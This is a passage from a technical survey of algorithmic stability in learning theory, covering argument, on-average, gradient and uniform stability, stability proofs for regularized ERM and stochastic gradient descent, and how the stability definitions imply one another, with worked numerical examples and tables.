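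A single bound on the model's movement thus covers many losses. The average of n numbers in [0, 1] moves by at most 1/n when one number changes, so γ is at most L/n, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. L is 1 for absolute distance, 2 for squared distance and 10 for a loss that rises from 0 to 1 as the distance goes from 0.1 to 0.2.

Fan and Lei (2024) point out in *High-Probability Generalization Bounds for Pointwise Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that measuring the change in the model also helps when the training objective differs from the loss of interest. Regularized training minimizes a loss plus a penalty such as λ‖w‖². The slope of the penalty grows without limit as w grows, so the sum has no finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded space. The loss alone may still have one, in which case a bound on how far the model moves gives stability for the loss but not for the sum.

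Liu and colleagues note that a bound on the change in loss need not bound the change in the model. It does if the loss is the absolute distance between the prediction and the correct value, and the correct value can be any number. When the correct value is above both predictions, the two losses differ by exactly the difference between the predictions, so a bound on the change in loss at every test point also bounds the change in every prediction.

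### What smoothness and low training error add

The Lipschitz constant can be very large or infinite. Squared loss has no finite constant when the parameters are unbounded. In deep networks, the constant can be large because layers multiply each other's effects. For example, if a network multiplies its input by ten weights in turn, all equal to 2, changing one weight by 0.01 changes the output by 5.12 times the input.

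Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, avoid the Lipschitz constant by averaging the model's movement. An algorithm is ℓ₂ on-average model ε-stable if

(1/n) Σᵢ E‖A(S) − A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)‖² ≤ ε²,

where the replacement examples are fresh random draws and the expectation also covers the algorithm's own randomness. They define an ℓ₁ version too, without the squares, and for that version the ordinary conversion applies: with an L-Lipschitz loss, the expected gap is at most Lε in absolute value.

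The squared version needs only a smooth, nonnegative loss. A loss is s-smooth if its gradient with respect to the parameters changes by at most s times the distance between two models. Lei and Ying's bound is then

E[R(S) − R̂(S)] ≤ sε²/2 + ε√(2s E[R̂(S)]).

The proof starts from the renaming identity, by which the expected gap is the average over i of E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)]. If replacing example i moves the model by Δᵢ, then by smoothness the loss at zᵢ rises by at most Δᵢ times the length of its gradient at A(S), plus sΔᵢ²/2. Smoothness also implies that a gradient step of size 1/s lowers the loss by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2s. Since the loss cannot go below 0, the length of the gradient is at most √(2sℓ). Averaging over the training examples and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the products gives the bound.

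This bound uses the slope of the loss at the training examples, where training has made the loss small, instead of the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere. With s = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.01 when the expected training error is 0.5, 0.0015 when it is 0.01, and 0.00005 when it is 0. A Lipschitz bound with L = 1 would be 0.01 in all three cases.

The bound can be reasonably tight even where uniform stability fails. For example, the average of n = 100 normally distributed numbers with variance 1, scored by squared distance, has no finite γ. With s = 2, ε² = 2/n² and an expected training error of 0.99, the bound is 0.028, compared with an exact expected gap of 0.02.

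Lei and Ying prove a similar result for convex losses with less regular gradients. The benefit of a low training error shrinks as the gradients become less regular, and it disappears for losses with a kink, such as the hinge loss used in support vector machines. All these bounds apply only to the expected gap.

The squared definition is now commonly used. *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) applies it to network weights, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) applies it to a training method that carries part of each step into the next.

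### When the model moves and the loss does not

Neural networks can have very different parameters and still compute the same function. For example, suppose a network with two hidden units outputs v₁max(0, w₁x) + v₂max(0, w₂x), where (w₁, v₁) = (1, 2) and (w₂, v₂) = (−1, 1). Swapping the two units moves the parameter vector by √10 but leaves the output unchanged for every x. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. If changing one training example makes an algorithm learn the same units in a different order, its argument stability is poor even though its uniform stability is unaffected.

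Rescaling w₁ by 100 and v₁ by 1/100 also preserves the output but moves the parameters by about 99.

A linear model's weights can change in any direction orthogonal to every input without changing its predictions. Suppose the second coordinate of every input is 0, and an algorithm sets the second weight to 1,000 times the share of positive labels in its sample. With 1,000 examples, changing one label changes that weight by 1 but doesn't affect any prediction. Gradient descent doesn't have this problem, because the gradient of the loss in such a direction is 0 and the weight stays at its starting value.

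When the training error has many minimizers, an algorithm may switch between distant ones that are equally good. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen handle this by measuring distance to the whole set of minimizers. For Lipschitz losses, they bound the excess risk if the training error grows at least quadratically with that distance, without assuming that the selected minimizer is stable.

Comparing predictions instead of parameters would avoid these problems, but the result still depends on the choice of distance. If one example is removed from the memorizing learner's training set, the old and new models disagree on a fresh input with probability 0, but the largest difference between their predictions is the maximum possible, so only the largest difference reveals the memorization.

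The choice of norm can greatly change the measured size of a parameter change. If each of a million weights changes by 0.001, the largest change is 0.001, the Euclidean norm is 1 and the sum of the absolute changes is 1,000. Any of these can give a valid bound, but each needs a Lipschitz constant for the same norm. The constant α therefore has little meaning by itself. It also depends on the units of the inputs. Measuring the inputs of a linear model in metres instead of kilometres makes them 1,000 times larger and the weights 1,000 times smaller, so α falls by a factor of 1,000 while the product LBα stays the same.

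### When a tiny move changes the loss

The 0-1 loss has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a bound on the change in the model can't be converted into a bound on the change in this loss. If replacing a training example moves a classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.5001, the loss at the input 0.50005 changes by 1, and the same can happen however small the move is.

A small change in the model still implies a small change in the loss on average here. If the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], 1 in 10,000 lies between the two thresholds, so the expected change in loss at a new point is 0.0001. As with hypothesis stability, this average does not bound the change in loss at the replaced training example.

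### What the geometry adds

With a bound on the movement of the model, one can also ask where the learned model is likely to be. Liu and colleagues show that it stays close to its mean. In a Hilbert space, where lengths and angles work as in ordinary Euclidean space, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖A(S) − E[A(S)]‖ ≤ α√(2n ln(2/δ)).

The proof follows that of McDiarmid's inequality, but each update to the expected model is a vector of length at most α. These updates partly cancel, so the sum of n of them typically has length of order α√n rather than αn.

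The learned model therefore almost always lies in a small ball around one fixed model, so uniform convergence need only hold over this ball, not the whole class. Liu and colleagues call the ball the "algorithmic hypothesis class". They measure its richness by its Rademacher complexity, the average correlation that the best-fitting model in the ball achieves with random signs attached to the inputs. This complexity is at most rB/√n for a ball of radius r. Here r is of order α√n, so the bound is of order αB.

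With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the gap is then at most

2LBα√(2 ln(2/δ)) + M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Since γ ≤ LBα, the first term corresponds to the stability error. Unlike in the 2002 bound, it has no factor √n, and it grows only like √ln(1/δ). Liu and colleagues found the result essentially equivalent to earlier ones when α is of order 1/n, because the sampling error then dominates. For less stable algorithms, the new bound is much tighter. With n = 10,000, M = 1 and LBα = 0.01, it is about 0.07 at 95 per cent confidence. For γ = 0.01, the 2002 bound exceeds 2 and the Chebyshev bound is 0.18.

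This is consistent with the lower bound of order γ ln(1/δ) for uniform stability because Liu and colleagues also assume that the loss is a Lipschitz function of a single linear prediction, whereas Dewasurendra's lower-bound construction takes maxima over a huge number of features. The assumption also excludes most neural networks, whose predictions are not linear in their parameters. Liu and colleagues suggest applying the result to networks trained one layer at a time, with the other layers frozen.

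The stability term also depends on the shape of the space. In some non-Hilbert spaces, inputs added with random signs cancel less, and the stability term grows by a factor of n^(1/p − 1/2) for some p between 1 and 2. This factor is 10 when p = 4/3 and n = 10,000.

### Comparing gradients

When the training error is not a convex function of the parameters, a training algorithm may reach only a point where its gradient is small. Such points can have very different risks, so comparing the learned model's risk with the best possible one may not be informative. A more modest goal is to show that the gradient of the risk is small too, so that the learned model is also nearly a stationary point for fresh data. By the triangle inequality,

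‖∇R‖ ≤ ‖∇R̂‖ + ‖∇R − ∇R̂‖,

with all gradients taken at the learned model. Optimization theory bounds the first term on the right. The second is a generalization gap for gradients.

To bound it, Lei introduced uniform stability in gradients. An algorithm has this property with constant γ_grad if, for every test point z and any two samples that differ in one example, the gradients of the two models' losses at z differ by at most γ_grad. For randomized algorithms, Lei takes the root mean square of the difference over the random choices. The resulting bound is

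E‖∇R − ∇R̂‖ ≤ 4γ_grad + √(V/n),

where V is the expected variance of the loss gradient on a fresh example. Even a fixed model has a sampling error of order √(V/n). The renaming identity is not enough for the proof, because it would allow gradient errors in opposite directions to cancel before one measures their length.

Lei's bound does not depend on the number of parameters d, unlike bounds that require the two gradients to be close for every model at once, which are typically of order √(d/n). With a million parameters and 10,000 examples, √(d/n) is 10, while Lei's bound is 0.05 if γ_grad = 0.01 and V = 1.

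If the loss is s-smooth, argument stability α implies gradient stability sα. Gradient stability implies neither argument stability nor stability of the loss. Suppose the examples are random signs z, the model is a number w between −1 and 1, and the loss is (1 − wz)/2. The gradient with respect to w is −z/2 for every w, so every algorithm has γ_grad = 0. But if an algorithm sets w to the majority sign in its sample, changing one example can switch w from −1 to 1, which changes the loss by 1 for either value of z. Gradient stability also depends on the parameterization. Swapping two hidden units swaps the corresponding entries of the gradient, even though the loss stays the same.

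Fan and Lei proved the first high-probability version, without assuming that the loss is convex or smooth. They also allow a separate constant γᵢ for each position in the sample, which they call pointwise uniform stability. ("Pointwise" refers here to the position of the replaced example, not to the test point.) If no gradient is longer than M_grad, the gap between gradients is of order at most

γ_rms ln n ln(1/δ) + M_grad√(ln(1/δ)/n),

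where γ_rms is the root mean square of the γᵢ. This can be much smaller than the largest γᵢ. If an algorithm uses only 100 of its 10,000 examples and is equally sensitive to each of them, γ_rms is a tenth of the largest constant. The same idea works for losses, and Wang and colleagues use both forms.

*Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)* (2024) criticizes the dependence on the largest possible gradient and derives a sharper bound. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen then removed the ln n factor, as they did for losses, and the main sampling term in their bound depends on the variance of the gradient.

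The usefulness of these bounds depends on how stable the gradients are. Lei's analysis of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model using one randomly chosen example at a time, requires far fewer steps than examples. With n examples and about n^(2/3) steps, it bounds the expected length of the risk's gradient by order n^(−1/6). Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1 for a million examples and 10,000 steps.

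### Losses without gradients

Gradient stability needs a gradient, which does not exist where a loss has a kink. For such losses Lei returns to argument stability and replaces the risk by a smoothed version, its Moreau envelope:

R_ρ(w) = min_v [R(v) + ρ‖w − v‖²].

At each w, the envelope is the minimum, over all models v, of the risk at v plus a penalty for the distance between v and w. If the risk is ρ-weakly convex, meaning that adding (ρ/2)‖w‖² makes it convex, the envelope has a gradient everywhere. A small envelope gradient at w means w is close to a nearly stationary point of the original risk.

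If the training error is also ρ-weakly convex and the loss is L-Lipschitz, the expected distance between the gradients of the two envelopes at the learned model is at most

4L/√n + √(32Lρα).

Because of the square root, α must be much smaller here than for smooth losses to give an equally small bound. With L = ρ = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.61 at α = 0.01 and drops below 0.1 only when α falls to about 0.0001.

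With heavy-tailed data, the largest change in gradient over all test points may be infinite. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) therefore averages the change in the gradient of a smoothed loss. Its definition has one condition at a fresh example and another at the training example that was replaced. Hypothesis stability and its pointwise form differ in which of these two points they use.

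## How is stability proved for regularized learning and gradient descent?

Most stability proofs for practical algorithms have two parts. The first bounds how far the trained model moves when one training example changes, which is called argument stability. The second multiplies that bound by the Lipschitz constant of the loss to get uniform stability. Only the first part depends on the algorithm. In regularized ERM, the curvature of the penalty limits how far the model moves, while in gradient descent the model can't move far because training takes a limited number of small steps.

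### Regularized ERM

Regularized ERM adds a penalty for large models to the training error. In Theorem 22 of Bousquet and Elisseeff, the algorithm returns the function g that minimizes

F_S(g) = (1/n) Σⱼ ℓ(g, zⱼ) + λ‖g‖².

The functions belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, in which each prediction g(x) is the inner product of g with a vector that represents x. Linear models are the simplest case. The theorem uses three constants:

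- λ > 0 is the weight of the penalty.
- κ bounds the length of the vectors that represent inputs, so |g(x)| ≤ κ‖g‖.
- σ bounds the slope of the loss. The loss is convex in the prediction and changes by at most σ times the change in the prediction.

The theorem states that the algorithm has uniform stability

β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn).

For the proof, let F₋ᵢ be the same objective without the i-th loss, let f minimize F_S and let f′ minimize F₋ᵢ. Because of the penalty, moving away from a minimizer raises either objective by at least λ times the squared distance. Hence

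F_S(f′) − F_S(f) ≥ λ‖f′ − f‖² and F₋ᵢ(f) − F₋ᵢ(f′) ≥ λ‖f′ − f‖².

When we add these inequalities, everything the two objectives share cancels, and only the i-th loss remains:

2λ‖f′ − f‖² ≤ (1/n)[ℓ(f′, zᵢ) − ℓ(f, zᵢ)] ≤ (σκ/n)‖f′ − f‖.

Dividing by 2λ‖f′ − f‖ gives ‖f′ − f‖ ≤ σκ/(2λn). Replacing f with f′ changes any loss by at most σκ‖f′ − f‖, which is at most σ²κ²/(2λn), as the theorem states. With σ = κ = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.005.

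The objective F₋ᵢ still divides by n. An algorithm that trains on n − 1 examples divides by n − 1, which gives the remaining losses slightly more weight against the penalty. The model can then move twice as far. Suppose the model is a single number g, the loss is |g − y|, and every label is 100 except one, which is −100. With the same λ and n, the algorithm returns 4.99 with the odd example and 5 without it, a change of 0.01 instead of 0.005. Replacement avoids the problem because both samples have n examples. The same proof then leaves two losses instead of one and gives γ ≤ σ²κ²/(λn). The 2002 bound on the training error needs only this replacement bound, so it remains valid.

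Bousquet and Elisseeff apply the theorem to support vector machines, whose hinge loss has σ = 1, and to ridge regression. Their support vector machine has no constant offset term, and they leave open whether the proof can include one. For ridge regression with responses between 0 and B, they give β ≤ 2κ²B²/(λn). This bound is too small because it assumes that the slope of the squared loss is at most 2B, but predictions can fall outside the range of the responses. In one case, B = κ = 1, λ = 0.1 and there are 999 examples with input 0.316 and response 1. Adding one example with input −1 and response 1 changes the loss at that example by 0.07, while the formula gives a limit of 0.02. Bousquet and Elisseeff also show that predictions have size at most κB/√λ. The slope is then at most 2B(1 + κ/√λ), and Theorem 22 gives a limit of about 0.35.

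### What stability costs in fit

A larger λ makes the algorithm more stable but pulls it further from the data. To compare the two effects, take any fixed model u of norm D. Since the algorithm minimizes F_S, its training error is at most that of u plus λD². Its expected risk exceeds its expected training error by at most γ. Therefore

E[R(S)] ≤ R(u) + λD² + σ²κ²/(λn).

The table shows the last two terms for σ = κ = D = 1 and n = 1,000.

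| λ | Cost in fit, λD² | Stability bound, γ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1.001 |

The sum is smallest at λ = σκ/(D√n), where it equals 2σκD/√n. At this λ, the stability constant is of order 1/√n, so a useful high-probability guarantee requires one of the bounds published since 2018.

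Theorem 22 applies to the exact minimizer, whatever algorithm is used to compute it, but in practice training stops before reaching it. As with the excess-risk bounds for ERM, the optimization error is harmless only if it is very small. To keep the resulting change in loss below 0.005 in the example above, the objective must be within 0.0000025 of its minimum.

### Following two runs of gradient descent

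Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, analysed the training procedure itself, so their bounds don't require it to reach a minimum. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from a fixed model w₀ and takes T steps of the form

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ∇ℓ(wₜ, z),

where z is a training example chosen at random and ηₜ is the step size. Imagine two runs on samples that differ in one example. Both runs make the same random choices of position, and Δₜ is the distance between their models after t steps. At first Δₜ = 0. It stays 0 until the runs first reach the position where the samples differ.

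At each later step, the two runs use the differing examples with probability 1/n. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, each model then moves by at most ηₜL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2ηₜL. When the runs use the same example, both take a gradient step on the same function from different points. If that function is convex and s-smooth and the step size is at most 2/s, the step does not increase the distance.

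To prove this, let f be the function, v and w the two models, and q = ∇f(v) − ∇f(w). The function φ(u) = f(u) − ⟨∇f(w), u⟩ is convex and s-smooth and has its minimum at w. A gradient step of size 1/s from v lowers φ by at least ‖q‖²/(2s), so φ(v) − φ(w) ≥ ‖q‖²/(2s). Swapping v and w gives a second inequality, and adding the two gives ⟨q, v − w⟩ ≥ ‖q‖²/s. After a step of size η, the squared distance is therefore

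‖v − w‖² − 2η⟨q, v − w⟩ + η²‖q‖² ≤ ‖v − w‖² − η(2/s − η)‖q‖²,

which is at most ‖v − w‖² when η ≤ 2/s. The limit on the step size is necessary. On f(w) = sw²/2, a step multiplies every distance by |1 − ηs|, which exceeds 1 as soon as η exceeds 2/s.

Only the steps that use the differing example can push the runs apart, so the expected distance grows by at most 2ηₜL/n per step. Summing over all steps and multiplying by L gives

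γ ≤ (2L²/n) Σₜ ηₜ.

In this bound, γ limits the change in the loss averaged over SGD's random choices. With a constant step size, each pass over the data adds 2L²η to the bound. For L = 1 and η = 0.01, the bound is 0.02 after one pass and 0.2 after ten.

The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose each example is a random sign z and the loss is a constant minus Lwz, where w is a number. This loss is convex and its gradient does not depend on w, so steps on shared examples leave the distance between the two runs unchanged. Each use of the differing example increases that distance by exactly 2ηL, so the bound holds with equality.

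### When to stop

Longer training lowers the training error but raises the stability constant. Let D be the distance from w₀ to a minimizer of the training error. A classical bound, which Hardt and colleagues take from Nemirovski and Yudin, states that the average of the T models has an expected training error within D²/(2ηT) + L²η/2 of the minimum. The average is also about twice as stable as the last model, with γ of about L²ηT/n. Adding the two and choosing the best η bounds the excess risk by

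(DL/√n) √((n + 2T)/T).

For D = L = 1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.0173 after one pass and 0.0145 after ten, and it approaches 0.0141 as the number of passes grows. More passes don't increase the bound if the steps shrink to match. Ten passes require steps about one-eighth the size of those used for one pass.

Stopping SGD early acts much like adding a penalty. Setting λ = 1/(2ηT) turns the penalty's training-error term λD² into D²/(2ηT) and its stability bound L²/(λn) into 2L²ηT/n, which are the corresponding terms for SGD.

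Lei and Ying cite a 2018 result by Chen, Jin and Yu that a method that converges faster must be less stable. Suppose that after T steps a method is within e(T) of the lowest training error and has a stability constant of g(T)/n. Its excess risk is then at most e(T) + g(T)/n, but no algorithm can guarantee an excess risk below order 1/√n for all convex Lipschitz problems. If n is chosen so that this lower bound equals 2e(T), then g(T)/n must be at least e(T). Since that n is of order 1/e(T)², g(T) must be at least of order 1/e(T). The stability constant must therefore grow at least like T/n for a method whose error falls like 1/T, and at least like T²/n for accelerated methods, whose error falls like 1/T².

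### Losses with more curvature

If every loss is μ-strongly convex, a step on a shared example brings the two runs closer. For step sizes up to 1/s, it multiplies their distance by at most 1 − ημ. The pushes from the differing example then fade like a geometric series, and

γ ≤ 2L²/(μn)

however long training lasts. Hardt and colleagues also prove a bound of (2L² + sM)/(μn) for steps that shrink like 1/(μt).

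Strong convexity usually comes from a penalty. The penalty λ‖w‖² has μ = 2λ, so the bound becomes L²/(λn). Liu and colleagues point out that this matches the bound for exact regularized ERM under replacement. Hardt and colleagues let L include the slope of the penalty over a ball that contains the models, which makes their constant somewhat larger. L need not include this slope, because the penalty is the same in both runs and the differing example separates them only through the loss.

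Lei and Ying show that the individual losses need not be convex if the training error is. For an L-Lipschitz loss, they bound the root-mean-square distance between the runs by

4LC Σₜ ηₜ/n + 2L√(C Σₜ ηₜ²/n),

where C is the product of the factors 1 + s²ηₜ². With L = s = 1, n = T = 10,000 and η = 0.01, this is about 0.14, seven times the convex bound. One use is training a classifier to rank positive examples above negative ones, where the objective is convex but the loss on a single example may not be.

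### Losses that are not convex

Without convexity, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the runs by 1 + ηs, so with a constant step size, a tiny initial difference can grow exponentially.

Gradient descent on the full training error can amplify a small change in the data when the loss is non-convex. Let each example be a random sign z, either −1 or 1, and let the loss near w = 0 be a constant minus w²/2 minus zw. If a sample of 10,000 contains equally many of each sign, the average loss has a local maximum at w = 0, and a model that starts there stays there. Changing one sign from −1 to 1 gives the average loss a slight slope at 0, so the model moves away. With steps of 0.01, the distance between the two models after t steps is 0.0002 × (1.01ᵗ − 1), which reaches 1 after about 860 steps. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable form of stability for full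 gradient descent in the non-convex case.

SGD has an advantage here because it usually takes many steps before it first uses the differing example. The probability that it does so within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. If the steps also shrink, with ηₜ ≤ c/t, they are already small when the runs separate, and the later expansions multiply to at most about (T/t₀)^(sc). For losses between 0 and 1, this gives

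γ ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(s(n − 1)))(T/t₀)^(sc).

A larger t₀ increases the first term and reduces the second. The best choice leads to

γ ≤ ((1 + 1/(sc))/(n − 1)) (2cL²)^(1/(sc+1)) T^(sc/(sc+1)).

With L = s = c = 1 and n = 10,000, the best t₀ for a single pass is about 141, and γ is at most 0.028. The bound grows like √T, reaching 0.089 after ten passes and 0.28 after a hundred. For convex losses with the same step sizes, the bound is only about 0.003 after a hundred passes.

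Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, slows this growth by replacing s with s minus the decay rate. A decay rate of 0.5 lowers the bound after a hundred passes from 0.28 to 0.048. Dropout, which sets a random part of each gradient to zero, reduces how far the differing example pushes the runs apart.

The theorem's main weakness is that its step sizes must shrink like 1/t. After a million steps, step sizes of 1/t add up to only about 14, whereas constant step sizes of 0.01 add up to 10,000. *Stability of SGD* (2021) notes that constant steps are very important in practice and that the methods of Hardt and colleagues give only an exponential bound for them. For steps proportional to 1/t, the 2021 paper proves matching upper and lower bounds that improve on the 2015 result over a wide range, for instance when T is between n and n¹⁰. In Hardt and colleagues' experiments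 with neural networks, the distance between the two runs grew more slowly than linearly, even where their theory allows exponential growth.

### Losses with kinks

The proof that gradient steps do not expand distances also fails for convex losses with a kink, such as the hinge loss. On f(w) = |w|, a gradient step of size 0.1 moves models at 0.001 and −0.001 to −0.099 and 0.099. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198, even though the data are the same.

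Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, showed that such growth is limited. For convex functions, ⟨q, v − w⟩ is never negative even at kinks, so a shared step adds at most η²‖q‖² ≤ 4η²L² to the squared distance. After T shared steps, the distance has grown to at most 2ηL√T. Including the steps that use the differing example, their result is

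γ ≤ 4L²(η√T + ηT/n).

The new term η√T does not shrink as n grows. With η = 1/√n and a single pass, it equals 1.

The next table compares the bounds for n = 10,000, L = s = 1 and losses between 0 and 1. Values above 1 give no information.

| Loss | Step size | 1 pass | 10 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex and smooth, μ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Convex and smooth | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
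| Convex with kinks | 0.01 | 4.0 | 13 | 44 |
| Smooth, not convex | 1/t | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.28 |

Bassily and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order. The shared examples in their construction have the loss max(0, x₁ − a, x₂ − a, …) for a tiny a > 0, and the differing example tilts all coordinates slightly upwards. The model starts at 0 and, without the tilt, stays there. Once the tilt has lifted every coordinate above a, each further step lowers a different coordinate by η. These steps are perpendicular, so j of them move the model a distance of η√j, which is 1 after 10,000 steps of 0.01. The construction needs about 10,000 dimensions and training that starts exactly at the kink. The argument would fail from a random starting point, and they leave open whether a lower bound still holds in that case.

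The stability bound for kinked losses is useful only when training is very long and the steps are tiny. For an excess risk of order 1/√n, the step sizes must sum to at least order √n to fit the data, while the square root of the sum of their squares must be at most of order 1/√n for stability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T step sizes is at most √T times that square root, so T must be at least of order n². With 10,000 examples, that is about 100 million steps, or 10,000 passes over the data.

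Yet a single pass of SGD with η of order 1/√n achieves the best possible rate of excess risk, so low risk does not require a small stability constant. The proof is direct and relies on each example being new to SGD when SGD uses it.

The direct argument fails at the second pass, and there the instability does real damage. In the worst case, a second pass with the same steps can raise the risk to a constant that does not shrink with n, as Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved. From the second pass on, they find that the worst-case excess risk is of order

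1/(ηT) + η√T.

The second term comes from the stability bound. The sum is smallest when η is of order T^(−3/4), and its minimum is of order T^(−1/4). With 10,000 examples and two passes, this is about 0.08, ignoring constants, compared with 0.01 after a single pass. Getting back to 0.01 by training longer takes about n² steps, so in the worst case any run that goes beyond one pass needs the long training times in the stability analysis.

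### How low training error slows the growth

The bounds so far charge the same amount for every use of the differing example, even late in training, when the model fits its data and the gradients are small. Lei and Ying's on-average model stability removes this pessimism. For nonnegative, convex and s-smooth losses and steps up to 2/s, they bound the average distance between the runs by

(2√(2s)/n) Σₜ ηₜ E√R̂(wₜ),

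where R̂(wₜ) is the training error after t steps. As in their bound on the expected gap, the training error takes the place of the Lipschitz constant.

If the training error falls like 1/t, the sum grows like √T instead of T. With s = 1, η = 0.1 and ten passes over 10,000 examples, the bound on the distance is about 0.018, compared with 2 from the earlier argument with L = 1. A good starting model also helps because its gradients are small from the beginning.

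Lei and Ying prove that when some model has zero risk, about n steps of constant size reduce the expected excess risk to order 1/n. They show that even in this case, the bound of Hardt and colleagues gives 1/√n at best.

Their method also covers losses between smooth and kinked, whose gradients change by at most a constant times the distance between the parameters raised to the power h. A value of h = 1 means smooth, and h = 0 allows kinks. For h of at least 1/2, about n steps still suffice for an excess risk of order 1/√n. For smaller h, the number of steps required is about n^((2−h)/(1+h)), which is again n² at h = 0. With 10,000 examples and h = 1/4, that is about 400,000 steps.

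### Training on many machines

In decentralized SGD, m workers hold n examples each, take gradient steps on their own data and average their models with those of their neighbours. Wang and colleagues give a uniform-stability bound for smooth convex losses and constant steps,

γ ≤ 4sL²η²T/(1 − ν) + 2L²ηT/(mn),

where ν is between 0 and 1 and is larger when information spreads more slowly through the network. The second term is the ordinary bound for a sample of mn examples. The first arises because the workers' models differ from one another, and more data does not reduce it.

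Setting η = 1/√T and T = mn does not give the 1/√(mn) rate that Wang and colleagues state, because η²T is then 1 and the first term stays constant. With 10,000 examples in total, L = s = 1 and η = 0.01, the first term is at least 4 after 10,000 steps, while the second is 0.02. A million steps of size 0.0001 would reduce the first term to 0.04/(1 − ν) and keep the second at 0.02. The network term may come from the proof rather than from decentralized training itself, since Wang and colleagues report that Bars and co-authors in 2024 obtained bounds similar to those for a single machine.

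## Which definitions imply which?

A stability proof usually shows that a practical algorithm satisfies one definition, most often uniform or argument stability. If the constant in that definition bounds the constant in another, exactly or within a factor of 2, the proof covers both. Some pairs of definitions are unrelated, so one constant can be 0 while the other is as large as the loss allows.

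### One algorithm under every definition

Let the data be 100 numbers, each 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The algorithm returns their average, and the loss is the squared distance from that average to the test number. We perturb the sample by replacing zᵢ with a fresh example zᵢ′.

The replacement changes the average only if the old and new examples differ, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Let T be the number of ones among the other 99 examples. When the two examples differ, the average moves between T/100 and (T + 1)/100. This changes the loss at the test number 0 by (2T + 1)/10,000 and the loss at the test number 1 by (199 − 2T)/10,000. Since T is 9.9 on average, the mean changes are 0.00208 and 0.01792. The definitions weight these two changes differently.

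| Definition | Calculation | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Error stability, mean absolute change | 0.18 × 0.00048 | 0.00009 |
| Hypothesis stability | 0.18 × (0.9 × 0.00208 + 0.1 × 0.01792) | 0.00066 |
| On-average stability | 0.18 × (0.5 × 0.00208 + 0.5 × 0.01792) | 0.0018 |
| Pointwise hypothesis stability | the same | 0.0018 |
| Error stability, every sample | largest change in risk, at T = 99 | 0.0179 |
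| Uniform stability | largest change in loss, at T = 99 and test number 0 | 0.0199 |

The renaming identity gives an expected generalization gap of 0.0018. The mean change in risk is about a twentieth of that gap and the hypothesis-stability constant is about a third of it, so neither is an upper bound on the gap, even for an algorithm as well behaved as averaging.

Hypothesis stability is too low here because it measures the change in loss at test points that include too few ones. A fresh test number is 1 only a tenth of the time. But when a replacement changes the average, the example removed was a 1 half the time, and the loss changes most at 1. The mismatch gets worse as ones become rarer. The hypothesis-stability constant equals the gap when ones have probability 0.5, but is only 5 per cent of it when they have probability 0.01.

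The risk changes even less. When the average rises, the loss at 0 rises and the loss at 1 falls, and these changes nearly cancel when weighted by 0.9 and 0.1. The resulting change in risk has size |2T − 19|/10,000.

Here, the loss at an example never rises when that example enters the sample, so no such cancellation affects on-average stability, and the signed and absolute means agree. The uniform-stability constant bounds the gap but is 11 times too large, because it also has to hold for a sample in which 99 of the other examples are ones.

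### The map of implications

Four of the implications between replace-one definitions are immediate:

- Uniform stability implies every other definition with the same constant, because a worst case is at least as large as any average.
- Error stability on every sample implies error stability on average, for the same reason.
- Hypothesis stability implies error stability on average. The change in risk is the mean change in loss over fresh points, and the absolute value of a mean is at most the mean absolute value.
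- Pointwise hypothesis stability implies on-average stability by the same inequality.

A fifth is less obvious. Pointwise hypothesis stability tests only at the example that was replaced, yet it also controls the change at fresh points. Let z be a fresh example, and let S* be the sample S with z in position i. Then

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z)| ≤ |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S\*), z)| + |ℓ(A(S\*), z) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z)|.

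Each term on the right compares two models at z, one trained on z and the other trained on another example in its place. After renaming, each term's expected value is at most the pointwise constant γ_pt, so the replace-one hypothesis-stability constant γ_hyp is at most 2γ_pt. Kutin and Niyogi also use S* as an intermediate step for their almost-everywhere notions, which allow rare exceptions.

The factor 2 is necessary. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and a learner is wrong only on an interval of length 0.01, except at its training inputs, where it is always right. The interval starts at the fractional part of the sum of the training inputs and wraps around at 1. At the replaced example, the loss changes with probability 0.01. At a fresh point, the old and new models are each wrong with probability 0.01, independently, so the loss changes with probability 0.0198.

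The next table covers every pair of definitions. Each entry shows whether a small constant under the row's definition implies a small constant under the column's. Where the implication fails, the entry names a counterexample.

| Small constant | Error, mean | Error, every sample | Hypothesis | On-average | Pointwise | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
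| Pointwise | yes | majority | yes | yes | – | majority |
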